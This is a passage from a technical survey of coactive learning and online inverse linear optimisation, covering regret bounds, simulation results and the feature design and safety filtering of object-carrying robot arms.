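### A sequence that no algorithm can learn quickly

In general, no algorithm can do better than 1/√T, because Shivaswamy and Joachims can construct, for any algorithm, a sequence of T rounds on which it does badly. The learner has two possible outputs, +1 and −1, and there are as many features as rounds. In round t, the feature list contains the chosen output in position t and zeros everywhere else. The utility in round t therefore depends only on the t-th weight, so what the learner finds out in one round is useless in all the others.

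The hidden weight for each round has size 1/√T and the opposite sign to the output the learner chooses, so w* has length exactly 1. Every proposal has utility −1/√T and the alternative has +1/√T, so the regret is 2/√T in every round, or 0.2 when there are 100 rounds. The user always returns the best output, with α = 1 and no slack, so poor feedback does not cause this regret. Since R is also 1, the regret exactly matches the preference perceptron's upper bound of 2/√T. Goetschalckx and colleagues found that the same sequence also attains their bound on the number of changes an expert has to make.

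The construction chooses the weights to contradict a particular learner, but choosing the signs at random beforehand works nearly as well, as Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*. Any learner then has an even chance of being right in each round, so the expected regret is halved but still falls at the same rate.

A real robot has a fixed list of features, and what it learns about distance while carrying a knife is still useful when it carries scissors. In the lower-bound sequence, however, each round introduces a feature that has never mattered before. In 2012 Shivaswamy and Joachims wrote that their upper bound could not be improved in general. In 2015 they added that the argument needs the number of features to grow with the number of rounds, and asked whether better algorithms exist when that number is fixed. Such algorithms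 do exist, so regret can fall faster than 1/√T with a fixed set of features.

### Simulations with searches and films

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the algorithm with simulated users on two public datasets. The Yahoo dataset contains search queries with lists of web pages, a set of features for each page, and relevance ratings from 0 to 4. The learner proposes a ranking, whose utility is the sum of the weighted features of its top five pages, with less weight given to lower positions. The learner can find the highest-scoring ranking just by sorting the pages by score, so it can meet the condition the proof depends on. The researchers used the weights that best fitted the ratings as w* and averaged their results over 20 random orders of the queries.

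The MovieLens dataset contains a million ratings of about 3,900 films by 6,040 people. The researchers used the ratings from half of these people to derive features for the films, and fitted a separate w* for each of the other 3,020. The learner then recommended films to each of these 3,020 users one at a time. In the 2012 experiment, it recommended 1,500 films to each user. A film left the pool once the learner had recommended it or the user had returned it.

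With strictly α-informative feedback, the preference perceptron's average regret fell towards zero on both datasets at every value of α tested (0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 in the 2015 paper). Regret was usually much lower after tens or hundreds of rounds, far sooner than the worst-case bound suggests. The value of α made more difference with films than with web searches. The simulated film viewer always returned the worst film that satisfied the condition, while the simulated searcher often did better than the condition required. The film results are therefore the more demanding test of weak feedback.

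Noisy feedback kept regret above zero in the web searches, and the researchers also tested it with films. Simulated users compared films by whole-number ratings. Rounding can make two films look equal even when the user's hidden weights give them slightly different utilities. Some users returned a film with the next higher rating available, and others returned one with the highest rating left. In both cases, regret was higher than with exact utilities.

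On web search, the perceptron needed fewer than 100 rounds where the dueling-bandit algorithm needed about 28,000, and its lead was just as large with noisy feedback. The dueling algorithm compared its current weights with the altered copy by merging their two rankings into one list and inferring from the user's response which weights were better. Merging makes little sense for single films, so in the film simulations the algorithm showed two films and the user picked the better one. The dueling algorithm again did substantially worse than the perceptron. Its regret there was based on the average utility of the two films, so the films chosen by the altered weights also counted toward it.

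A stronger competitor was the ranking support vector machine (SVM), an established method that stores every comparison and solves an optimisation problem to find weights consistent with as many of them as possible. It received the same kind of feedback as the perceptron. With noise-free feedback at α = 0.5, the perceptron did much better on films and about equally well on web search. With noisy feedback, the perceptron did significantly better on both datasets over most of the run.

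The SVM was also much slower. On web search, one run through the queries took about 20 hours with the SVM and about 20 minutes with the perceptron. For each film viewer, the SVM took about 260 seconds and the perceptron about 125. To limit the SVM's running time, the researchers retrained it only when the number of examples had grown by 10 percent, and they acknowledged in 2011 that more frequent training might have improved its results. The comparison shows that the perceptron can achieve good results with little computation, but not that its weights are better than those an SVM could find from the same corrections with unlimited computing time.

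The difference in computing time probably matters less for a robot arm, because a person may correct only a few dozen trajectories, and even an SVM can train quickly on so few examples. The number of corrections matters more, and in the noise-free web searches, regret fell about equally fast per round with both methods.

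## When regret can fall faster

With a fixed set of features, some algorithms keep total regret well below the √T growth that the preference perceptron's guarantee allows. A 2015 simulation gave an early sign of this in coactive learning, but no theorem covered it. The proof that explains it comes from research on a related problem, in which the learner watches an expert who always makes the best choice.

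### One template, several updates

In online convex optimisation, a learner picks a list of weights in each round and incurs a loss. The loss is a convex function of the weights, meaning its graph is straight or curves upwards. The learner then receives the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Standard methods guarantee that the learner's total loss exceeds that of any fixed list of weights by at most some amount E.

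Shivaswamy and Joachims pointed out in 2015 that a coactive learner, which isn't given a gradient, can use the feature difference, Δ = φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y), in its place. Let the loss of weights w be −w · Δ, which is the proposal's score under w minus the score of the user's version. The gradient of this loss is −Δ, which the learner can calculate. In their template, the learner proposes its highest-scoring output as before, then passes the gradient to any online convex optimisation method, which returns the new weights.

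The learner proposes the output that its weights score highest, so its own loss is never negative. The loss of the true weights w* is minus the user's gain. The guarantee therefore carries over, and the user's gains add up to at most E. If the feedback is strictly α-informative, total regret is at most E/α. The preference perceptron is the version that uses plain gradient descent.

The exponentiated version multiplies each weight by an exponential function of the matching entry of Δ, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It assumes that the user's weights are also non-negative and add up to 1, although listing every feature twice, once with its sign reversed, allows for negative weights. The algorithm requires the number of rounds, T, and the largest possible feature value, S, in advance. In return, the main term of the bound on average regret becomes 2S log N/(α√T), where N is the number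 of features.

The exponentiated algorithm has a lower regret bound than the perceptron when few features matter. Suppose there are 1,000 features with values between −1 and 1, and α is 1. The perceptron's bound is about 63/√T for a user who cares about only one feature and 2/√T for a user who cares about all of them equally. The exponentiated bound is about 14/√T for both users. In the simulations with searches and films, the exponentiated algorithm did slightly better in early rounds and about equally well later. Shivaswamy and Joachims had to use a shrinking step size, for which they had no proof, because the two algorithms behaved almost identically with the fixed one.

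The convex version measures regret by applying a convex loss to each shortfall in utility, so one dangerous trajectory can count for more than many slightly clumsy ones. The learner takes smaller steps over time and, after each step, moves its weights back into a bounded set that contains w*. Average loss still approaches its minimum at 1/√T. However, only positive slack counts in this bound, so a user's unusually good corrections no longer make up for poor ones.

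The second-order version is for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. It also keeps an N × N matrix A, which starts as ε times the identity matrix. Each round adds γΔΔᵀ to A, where γ is a constant and ΔΔᵀ contains the products of all pairs of entries of Δ. The learner then moves its weights by A⁻¹Δ instead of Δ, so it takes long steps in directions that past corrections have not covered and short steps in directions they have covered often. With strictly α-informative feedback, average loss approaches its minimum at a rate of N log T/T. The bound now grows with the number of features, and moving the weights back into the bounded set takes about N³ operations. Bad feedback also raises the bound more, because the bound includes the square of the slack.

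### A logarithmic curve without a theorem

Shivaswamy and Joachims compared the second-order and convex algorithms using a quadratic loss and noise-free feedback. On both datasets, the second-order algorithm's total loss grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, as the theorem predicted, while the convex algorithm's grew much faster.

Surprisingly, total regret in plain utility followed the same pattern, even though the theorem did not apply to it because plain regret is a linear loss with no curvature. The researchers described the finding as purely empirical. One simulation cannot show how regret grows in the long run, but the difference between the two rates is large enough to be worth explaining, since after 10,000 rounds √T is 100 and log T is about 9.

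### Learning from an expert's best choices

In online inverse linear optimisation, the learner sees a set of options, recommends one, then sees which one an expert chose. The expert always chooses the option with the highest utility, which is a fixed weighted sum that the learner never observes. Cai and colleagues give the example of a medical resident who recommends a treatment for each patient, then sees which treatment the attending physician chooses. In coactive terms, the options are the feature lists φ(x, y) of the available trajectories, and the user always returns y*, so α is 1 and there is no slack.

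Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider introduced the problem in 2017. Like the coactive template, their approach treats the difference between the recommended and chosen options as a gradient, and its total regret grows as √T.

Later researchers made better use of each choice. If the expert prefers one option to another, w* must lie on one side of a plane, so each choice shrinks the region where w* could be. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel recommended options using a central point of the remaining region, which made total regret logarithmic in T. Gollapudi and colleagues used the centre of gravity of the region after enlarging it by a margin of 1/T. Whenever a recommendation's regret exceeds 1/T, the enlarged region loses at least a fixed fraction of its volume. The enlarged region always contains a ball of radius 1/T, so regret can exceed 1/T only about N log T times.

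These regions become complicated because each round can add another face. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) estimated that the centre-of-gravity method needs at least N⁵T³ operations per round. They obtained the same regret bound with the online Newton step, and their computation per round does not grow with T. The second-order perceptron is also based on this step. In *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness*, Sakaue (2026) then removed the need to move the weights back into a bounded set. As with the preference perceptron, only the relative sizes of the weights affect the recommendation.

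In August 2026, Dewasurendra removed log T from the regret bound in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, but the computation per round grew exponentially with the number of features. In September, Cai and colleagues obtained a bound of the same order with about N² operations per round, plus the search for the best option. An AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found their main result from a single prompt.

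The same month, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduced the dependence on N to √N, which is the best possible. Its algorithm makes random recommendations and has no polynomial limit on its running time, and the bound holds for expected regret. In October, Gupta and colleagues achieved √N with a deterministic algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

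*Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) considers options that are lists of whole numbers, with a single best option in every round. Some list of weights then separates the best option from all the others by at least a fixed margin. As a result, both the total regret and the number of wrong recommendations stay below limits that do not depend on T. The number of waypoints above a laptop would be a suitable feature, but path length would not, because it need not be a whole number.

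The table gives the exact settings. "Apart" refers to ordinary straight-line distance except where the table states otherwise.

| Source | Weights and options allowed | Total regret, without constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues, gradient descent | Possible weights at most D apart, options at most K apart | DK√T |
| Bärmann and colleagues, multiplicative weights | Weights non-negative and adding up to 1, options at most K apart in any one feature | K√(T log N) |
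| Besbes and colleagues | Weights of length 1, options at most 1 apart | N⁴ log T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | Weights and options of length at most 1 | N log T |
| Sakaue and colleagues | Possible weights at most D apart, options at most K apart | BN log(DKT/(BN)) |
| Dewasurendra; Cai and colleagues | Weights and options of length at most 1 | N |
| Sakaue, September 2026; Gupta and colleagues | Weights and options of length at most 1 | √N |
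| Kitaoka | Weights non-negative and adding up to 1, whole-number options, one best option | N²M log(2M) |

B is the most that the difference in utility between two options can change when one possible list of weights is replaced by another. M is the length of the list of feature ranges.

### Why the number of features matters

These results are consistent with the lower bound of order 1/√T on every algorithm's average regret, because the sequence that proves the bound introduces a new feature in every round. With N features, an adversary can do this in only N rounds.

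Sakaue and colleagues used this idea to prove their lower bound, introducing a new feature with a randomly signed weight in each of the first N rounds. If weights and options have length at most 1, expected total regret is at least √N after N or more rounds. The 2025 paper gives this lower bound as N instead of √N because it allows options whose length grows with √N. When N equals T, the √N bound matches the old lower bound of √T. The best achievable total regret is therefore of order √T while there are fewer rounds than features, and of order √N after that.

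Cai and colleagues note that the lower bound for their version of the problem would hold even if the learner found out the size of its loss after every round. The problem is hard because the learner has to choose before it finds out. In the worst case, then, the lack of numerical ratings in this kind of feedback increases the learner's regret by at most a constant factor.

Learning can also be easier than the number of features suggests. A variant of Cai and colleagues' algorithm has a regret bound proportional to the number of independent directions in the feedback. If a robot used hundreds of features but its user's corrections only changed three of them, the bound would depend only on those three.

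### Two signs are enough

Coactive learning needs a version of these results for feedback that is only an improvement. The 2025 proof by Sakaue and colleagues uses the expert's optimality only to establish the second of these two inequalities:

w · Δ ≤ 0 and w* · Δ ≥ 0

The first, which the preference perceptron's proof also uses, means that the learner's current weights favour the proposal. The second means that the true weights favour the feedback. Any improvement satisfies the second, not only the best option.

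Apart from constants, the 2025 update is the same as the second-order perceptron's, so the argument applies directly to the coactive algorithm. Let r = (w* − w) · Δ in each round. The two inequalities imply that the user's gain is nonnegative and that r is at least as large. Let B be an upper bound on r.

Now measure the squared distance between the learner's weights and the true weights as (w − w*) · A(w − w*). In one round, adding γΔΔᵀ to A raises this distance by γr². Moving the weights by A⁻¹Δ then lowers it by 2r and raises it by Δ · A⁻¹Δ, and moving them back into the bounded set cannot raise it. The distance starts at ε‖w*‖² and never falls below zero, so over all rounds

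2 × (sum of r) ≤ ε‖w*‖² + γ × (sum of r²) + (sum of Δ · A⁻¹Δ)

Since r lies between 0 and B, r² is at most Br. If γ = 1/B, the middle term is therefore no larger than the sum of r and can be subtracted from both sides. A standard inequality limits the last term to BN log(1 + 4R²T/(Bε)), where R is again the upper limit on the length of a feature list. The user's gains add up to no more than the sum of r, and strictly α-informative feedback makes each gain at least α times the regret. Hence

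total regret ≤ [ε‖w*‖² + BN log(1 + 4R²T/(Bε))] / α

The regret bound is of order (N log T)/α. Cai and colleagues state the main step for their own algorithm and note that it only requires the expert to do at least as well as the learner in each round. Their bound limits how far the learner falls short of the expert. Dividing it by α, which the definition of informativeness justifies, gives the comparison with the best option.

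The derivation largely explains the logarithmic curve from 2015. The loss does not have to be strongly convex, because the regret offsets the squared term. Shivaswamy and Joachims set γ to 1 in their simulation, which may be too large for this proof to apply, so the proof makes such a curve plausible but does not guarantee it for that run.

Sakaue and colleagues also proved a bound for experts who choose badly. They ran about log T copies of their method with different step sizes, which gave a bound of order N log T + √(QN log T), where Q is the total amount by which the expert's choices fall short of the best ones. Sakaue's algorithm from March 2026 achieves the same bound with a single copy. But Q also includes the shortfall left by ordinary partial improvements. For strictly α-informative feedback, the resulting bound on total regret is proportional to 1/α², whereas the argument from the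 two signs gives 1/α.

### Removing the logarithm

The logarithm in the bound comes from the sum of Δ · A⁻¹Δ. With a single feature, A is a number, and if the corrections are equal in size, each round contributes about 1/A. If every round adds the same amount to A, the contributions shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows as log T. Cai and colleagues make the additions larger as the steps get shorter, so that A grows as T² and the contributions shrink like 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which keeps their sum finite.

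Each addition to A also increases the measured distance to w*, so Cai and colleagues had to keep the additions small. Gupta and colleagues cancel an addition once the weights have moved far enough along its direction. This allows larger additions and reduces the bound from order N to order √N.

Their algorithm also needs only the two signs. When w* and all feature lists have length at most 1, the user's gains total at most 12.75√N. With strictly α-informative feedback, total regret is therefore at most 12.75√N/α, however long the robot is in use. Sakaue's algorithm from September is harder to transfer because it draws recommendations from a probability distribution instead of maximising a score, and its proof assumes optimal feedback.

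On the same scale, the preference perceptron's bound on total regret is 2√T/α. The newer bound is smaller only after about 41N rounds, or more than 4,000 rounds for a robot with 100 features. During the few dozen corrections that a person might make, the perceptron has the better guarantee. Both are worst-case bounds, so either algorithm could learn faster in practice.

The comparison is similar for the number of corrections. In the model by Goetschalckx and colleagues, people correct a trajectory only if they can gain at least κ. If people behave this way and κ is 0.1 on this scale, the limit on total gains with Gupta and colleagues' algorithm allows at most 180 corrections for two features and 1,275 for 100. With the preference perceptron, m corrections gain at least 0.1m in total but no more than 2√m, so there can be at most 400 corrections, whatever the number of features.

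### When a correction makes things worse

The second inequality fails when the user returns something worse than the proposal. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, November 2026) gives a bound that covers this case. Let L be the total utility lost in rounds where the user made the proposal worse. For weights and options of length at most 1, the paper's theorem implies that the user's net gains are at most of order √N + N^(1/4)√L. The paper's result for inverse optimisation uses the total shortfall from the best options, but the loss term in the underlying theorem includes only rounds in which r is negative. This can happen only when the feedback is worse than the proposal, so partial improvements add nothing to L.

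In the earlier example, the user returns a trajectory worth 0.10 less than the proposal in one round out of five. The expected loss is 0.02 per round, so L grows in proportion to T, and this bound on total regret grows as √T again. To keep the faster rate, the user has to make harmful corrections less and less often. Positive total slack still adds to the regret bound.

Cai and colleagues also allow for harmful feedback. If its total harm is at most C, their bound is of order N + C, but the learner must be given a limit on C in advance. Their algorithm's steps shrink so quickly that the weights can move only a limited total distance. If the harm exceeds the limit, bad feedback could push the weights so far from w* that even perfect feedback could never bring them back, and the learner would lose utility in every later round. The preference perceptron always adds the whole feature difference,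 so its weights can move any distance. Sakaue's November algorithm does not need to be given the amount of harm in advance.

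## Scoring a trajectory by the objects and people around it

Every guarantee so far takes the feature map φ as given. For a robot arm, somebody has to build it, which means deciding beforehand what a person might care about in a movement. Jain and colleagues built one for Baxter's checkout tasks and used the same design for the PR2's household chores. It splits the score into two parts, each with its own list of weights:

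score of y in context x = w_O · φ_O(x, y) + w_E · φ_E(x, y)

The first part covers the objects that the carried object passes. The second covers the movement, including the arm's posture, whether the carried object tilts or shakes, and how far it stays from nearby surfaces.

### Weights for pairs of attributes

Jain and colleagues describe each object by a list of yes-or-no attributes. Their example has six: heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. A laptop counts as fragile and electronic, and a glass table only as fragile. Because objects share attributes, a robot can apply a lesson about cups and laptops to a jug and a phone. If it kept separate weights for every pair of objects, that lesson would not carry over, and 50 kinds of object would make 2,500 pairs.

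The robot checks each waypoint of a trajectory against each object in the scene. It links the waypoint to the object if the carried object, at that waypoint, is within a set distance of colliding with the other object or is above it. For each link, it records four numbers. Three are the shortest distances to a collision along the two horizontal axes and the vertical axis. The fourth is 1 if the other object lies directly below the carried one and 0 otherwise.

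The first part of the score is then

the sum, over all links (j, k) and all attributes p and q, of a_p(k) × b_q × [w_pq · g(j, k)]

Here g(j, k) is the list of four numbers for waypoint j and object k. The factor a_p(k) is 1 if object k has attribute p and 0 otherwise, and b_q is 1 if the carried object has attribute q and 0 otherwise. Each pair of attributes has its own four weights, w_pq, which affect the score only when object k has attribute p and the carried object has attribute q.

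The order within a pair matters, because holding a liquid above an electronic device differs from holding the device above the liquid. Six attributes therefore make 36 pairs with four weights each, or 144 weights. None of the six stands for a person, and adding a seventh for people would raise the total to 196 weights.

### From a laptop to a remote control

Suppose the robot carries a cup of water, whose only attribute is liquid. All the weights are still zero, and the proposed path has three waypoints directly above a laptop, each at a height of 0.2 metres. The user returns a path that stays far enough from the laptop to have no links with it. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the second part of the score is the same for every path.

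The proposal's four numbers, summed over its three links, are (0, 0, 0.6, 3), and those for the user's path are all zero. The laptop is both fragile and electronic, so the correction changes the weights of two pairs, fragile–liquid and electronic–liquid, from zero to (0, 0, −0.6, −3) each. The weights of the other 34 pairs stay at zero.

Next, the robot must carry a bottle of juice past a remote control, which is electronic but not fragile. The direct path has two waypoints 0.2 metres above the remote control and scores −0.6 × 0.4 − 3 × 2 = −6.24. A detour scores 0, so the robot takes the detour, although nobody has taught it anything about juice or remote controls.

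Because a glass table is fragile, the same correction also makes the robot avoid carrying water over one, which the user never intended. Each time the user moves the path back over the table, the update adds (0, 0, 0.4, 2) to the fragile–liquid weights. After two such corrections, these weights are (0, 0, 0.2, 1), and the robot crosses the glass table again. The table below gives the score of each direct path before and after these corrections. A detour always scores 0.

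| Path of the liquid | After the laptop correction | After two more at the glass table |
|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop, three waypoints | −18.72 | −6.24 |
| Over the remote control, two waypoints | −6.24 | −6.24 |
| Over the glass table, two waypoints | −6.24 | 2.08 |

The robot still avoids the laptop because the electronic–liquid weights have not changed. The user has in effect distinguished between the two possible reasons for the first correction.

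One fault remains in these weights. The electronic–liquid weight on height is negative, so carrying water high above the remote control scores worse than carrying it low. The user's path had no links with the laptop, and a missing link adds four zeros, as if its distance were zero. The update therefore lowered the weight because of the proposal's height. Only later corrections that raise a path above an electronic device can make the weight positive.

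The formula also takes into account only the carried object and one other object at a time, so whatever its weights, it can't reflect that a shelf between the cup and the laptop makes the movement safer.

### Seventy-five features of the movement

The second part of the score uses 75 features. The robot computes most of them separately for the first, middle and last third of the trajectory's duration, because the requirements can change during the movement. For instance, an object has to come close to other things when the arm puts it down, but not midway. With separate features for each third, the robot can learn to keep a large distance early on and allow a small one at the end.

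| Group | Features per third | Features of the whole trajectory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm configuration | 9 | 0 | 27 |
| Orientation and oscillation of the carried object | 9 | 1 | 28 |
| Distances to surfaces | 4 | 8 | 20 |

The nine arm features are based on the positions of the wrist and elbow relative to the shoulder, measured by distance outwards, angle around it and height. Jain and colleagues describe six of the features as the largest and smallest of these values for both joints, but that would give twelve. The other three record where the elbow is when the gripper reaches its greatest distance, angle and height, because joints can lock near the limits of the arm's reach. These features let the robot learn to avoid contorted postures and may also help it move in ways that people nearby can anticipate.

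In each third of the trajectory, one feature is the cosine of the carried object's largest tilt away from its orientation at the goal. The cosine is 1 when there is no tilt and 0 when the object lies on its side. Small tilts change it very little. For example, a tilt of 10 degrees, which could spill a full cup, lowers it by only 0.015. Another feature records the largest tilt over the whole trajectory.

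The other eight features in each third come from spectrograms. A spectrogram cuts a signal into short stretches of time and measures how much slow and fast variation each one contains. This can distinguish two trajectories that lift a mug to the same height and set it down in the same place when one of them bobs up and down on the way. Their highest and lowest points could be identical, but the bobbing adds power at higher frequencies in the spectrogram of the mug's height. The robot computes a spectrogram for movement along each of the three axes and another for the tilt. It takes the average power at low and at high frequencies from each of the four, which gives the eight features.

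The distance features measure how close the carried object comes to the nearest surface below it, the surfaces beside it, the table and the goal. Two more features are the object's average vertical and horizontal distances from nearby surfaces over all the waypoints. The last six features come from a spectrogram of the object's height above whatever is beneath it. This height changes abruptly if the object barely clears the edge of a table, and more gradually if the arm lifts it up and over.

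None of these 75 features depends on the attributes of the carried object. If all tasks shared one set of weights, a robot that learned to keep a cup of water upright would also keep a dry sponge upright. Jain and colleagues model the score for each task separately, so the weights can differ, and the robot can start a new task with weights it learned on similar ones. But the second part of the score cannot apply a lesson about tilting only to liquids, as the first part can with a lesson about distance.

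### Sampling, sorting and updating

The robot should propose the trajectory with the highest score, but there are infinitely many trajectories, so it chooses from a candidate set, a finite number of trajectories that a planner samples for the task. The planner is a rapidly-exploring random tree or a faster version that grows one tree from the start and another from the goal.

Such a planner can return many nearly identical trajectories when run repeatedly, and if all the candidates are bad, the robot can only propose a bad one. Jain and colleagues used several methods to make the candidates more varied. They placed imaginary obstacles in the scene to force the planner to find other routes. They also randomly varied how often the planner tries to grow its tree toward the goal instead of toward a random configuration. In a third method, they put obstacles on the waypoints of trajectories already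 in the set so that the planner could not return those trajectories again.

Once the candidate set is complete, the robot scores each trajectory and sorts them to find the best. Scoring one trajectory takes 219 multiplications with six attributes. The learned score could also guide a planner that searches directly for high-scoring trajectories, but the experiments used sorting.

The learning algorithm, the trajectory preference perceptron (TPP), is the preference perceptron applied to these candidates. The robot proposes the top one, y, and when the user returns an improved trajectory, ȳ, it updates both lists of weights:

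w_O becomes w_O + φ_O(x, ȳ) − φ_O(x, y)

w_E becomes w_E + φ_E(x, ȳ) − φ_E(x, y)

The regret guarantee carries over, provided that the proposal really has the highest score.

Every correction changes both lists, whatever the user's reason for making it. A user who steers a cup around a laptop also moves the elbow and may bring the cup closer to a wall. As with the knife at the checkout, the update also raises the score for these side effects, until later corrections reverse the change.

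The scale of the features also affects how fast the robot learns. The first part sums its four numbers over all the waypoints, while the cosine of a tilt always lies between −1 and 1. If the planner stored the same path with twice as many waypoints, the object features and the updates to their weights would both roughly double, so a correction would change the score by roughly four times as much. Unless the designers rescale the features, the spacing of the waypoints therefore affects whether the robot learns faster about laptops or about tilting.

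### Which features did the work

Jain and colleagues compared the groups of features by training the TPP on checkout tasks with one group at a time, starting each task from zero weights. An expert had rated 1,300 trajectories from 1 to 5. nDCG@1 divides the rating of the robot's top choice by the best rating available, so a choice rated 4 gets 0.80 if the best candidate has a 5. nDCG@3 covers the top three places and gives less weight to the lower ones. The results are averages over 20 rounds of feedback, and all columns except the last give nDCG@1.

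| Features used | Simple items | Fragile items or surroundings | Sharp objects near people | Mean | Mean nDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of object attributes | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Arm configuration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Orientation and oscillation | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Distances to surfaces | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| All features | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

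The 28 features of the carried object's own motion scored 0.86, almost as high as the full set. The attribute pairs did much worse, even on the tasks with fragile items, where they seemed most relevant. From these pairs alone, the robot can learn to keep an egg carton near the table, but not to avoid jerks or a contorted arm. Still, every group did better on average than the hand-coded planner, which scored 0.57.

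This comparison probably understates the value of the attributes. They are meant to let the robot apply what it learned about one object to another, and a robot that starts every task from scratch has learned little it can apply. A bad trajectory is also often bad in several ways at once. If the paths that pass too close to a customer also tend to be jerky, the robot can use the motion features to rank them low without measuring the distance to the customer.

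The experiment also didn't leave out one group of features while keeping the rest, so we can't tell from it how much worse the full score would perform without the object attributes. The most suggestive results come from the tasks near people, where nDCG@3 was 0.73 with the attribute pairs alone, 0.72 with the motion features alone, and 0.80 with all the features. Combining groups clearly helped in these tasks, although the object attributes may not account for all of the gain.

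### When the robot misreads the scene

Jain and colleagues assumed that the robot knew its surroundings completely, including every object's attributes. They wanted to test learning from imperfect feedback and left uncertainty about the objects to future research. They suggested that a labelling program could supply the attributes in practice.

One such program, described in *Contextually Guided Semantic Labeling and Search for 3D Point Clouds* (2011), assigned ten attributes to objects in three-dimensional scans of homes and offices. Only two, heavy and electronics, match the six in the example. Others, such as wall and seating area, are more useful for deciding where to put things. Between 83 and 88 percent of the attributes the program assigned were correct, but it missed nearly 30 percent of those it should have assigned.

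A missed attribute can reverse the robot's decision. In the worked example, after the corrections at the glass table, carrying water over the laptop scores −6.24. If the program fails to mark the laptop as electronic, only the fragile–liquid weights apply and the same path scores 3.12. The robot then carries the water over the laptop. If the user corrects this, the update will change the fragile–liquid weights, which were already right.

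Modern vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can name far more objects than the programs of 2011, but they are less dependable about properties that do not show in a picture. In *PAC Bench*, Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake (2025) tested models of that time on properties such as material and weight, and on constraints such as whether an object is stable or closed. They found significant gaps in the models' understanding of basic physical concepts. A robot needs some of this knowledge to tell a full cup from an empty one, or a heavy box from a light one.

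### Penalties and prohibitions

In a weighted sum, high scores on some features can always outweigh a penalty on another. In the example, crossing the laptop lowers the score by 6.24 points. If the direct path gains 7 points from a smoother movement and a better posture, the robot still carries the water over the laptop. This may be acceptable for a laptop, but hardly for a knife carried near a person's face. A larger penalty makes this outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out. The user of a TPP also can't set the penalty directly, because the weights change only through corrections.

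The Cornell robots had one firm rule. Their planner discarded any path on which the arm would hit something, regardless of the path's score. Designers could enforce other limits in the same way. For example, before the robot ranks the candidate paths, they could remove any that bring a blade within 30 centimetres of a person.

The safety filter in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* enforces such limits while the arm moves. A language model receives the names of the carried object and the objects in the scene, and lists the unsafe combinations, such as a cup of water above a laptop. The system turns each combination into a forbidden region. About 45 times a second, the filter replaces the commanded joint speeds with the closest ones that keep the gripper out of these regions.

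In one test, people used remote control to steer a robot arm carrying a cup of water through a scene with a laptop and books. Without a filter, the arm violated at least one constraint 59 percent of the time. A filter that enforced only the geometric limits reduced this to 42 percent, and the full filter reduced it to zero.

The filter can enforce only the rules it receives. In a test with more than 50 known constraints, the language model found 99 percent of them when it considered one combination at a time, but only 60 percent of the constraints it proposed were correct. The researchers had adjusted the prompt until the model was accurate enough on these data, so it may do worse in new scenes. Unnecessary rules are safer than missing ones, although they may block movements the user would prefer. Even this system uses a weighted penalty for tilting a cup, because a strict limit could leave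 the arm with no permitted movement.

*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes a drink-pouring robot that separates the two jobs more sharply. A language model interprets an instruction, such as which cup to fill, but can only issue requests in a fixed format and never specifies a movement. Another part of the system plans the motion from a template and executes it only after checking for collisions and unreachable positions. A coactive robot could work the same way, using a learned score to choose among movements and separate checks to decide which movements are allowed.

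### Preferences that no feature measures

The attributes, the distances and the division into thirds all reflect the designers' guesses about what people care about, and they miss some reasonable preferences. For example, a customer might want the arm to slow down whenever it comes near. The score can't represent this preference because it only adds up separate features for distance and movement, and none of them measures speed close to a person.

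If no weighted sum of the features can reproduce a user's preferences, regret may level off above zero, as it did in the web searches with ratings of this kind. When the user moves the arm for a reason that no feature captures, the update still changes the weights of whatever features happened to differ between the original and corrected trajectories.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) examines this problem. Tracking uncertainty does not solve it, because the robot compares its possible explanations with one another without checking whether any of them is right. The paper proposes that the robot estimate how well its features can explain a person's input and learn less from input that they explain poorly. This protects the existing weights, but the robot still does not learn what the person wanted.

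In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) classify the Cornell system as one that uses hand-made features, and argue that nobody can list every relevant feature in advance. A robot could avoid the list by learning directly from the raw positions of the arm and objects, but it would need far more data. After one demonstration that keeps a cup away from a laptop, a robot without features might just as easily conclude that the person likes curved paths.

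They let the user teach a missing feature separately. To teach distance from a laptop, the user places the gripper above it and guides the arm away until the distance seems comfortable. The feature's value should be highest at the start and fall steadily, so each position ranks above all later ones and the user never has to assign a number. A recording of 20 positions therefore supplies 190 comparisons. The robot fits a function to several such recordings, adds it to the feature list and then learns its weight in the usual way. On a real seven-joint arm, the learned features closely resembled the true ones. Novices also taught useful features, though the pandemic limited that study to a simulated arm. Their features were noisier, and the benefits were less clear when the robot had to learn a task from scratch.

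Spoken corrections can now help define the features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but has a language model revise the features. If the user tells the robot not to spill coffee on a laptop, the model first writes code for a feature that measures distance from the laptop. It then broadens the feature to all electronic devices and removes features that seem irrelevant. The robot still learns the weights from demonstrations.

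The broadening step serves the same purpose as the attribute "electronic" in the Cornell score, except that nobody has to think of the attribute beforehand. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, an earlier method that could add features but not broaden them scored 1.00 in a simulated task where a feature was missing, but only 0.59 in a task where an existing feature was too narrow.

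## How people correct a trajectory, and what this does to the guarantee

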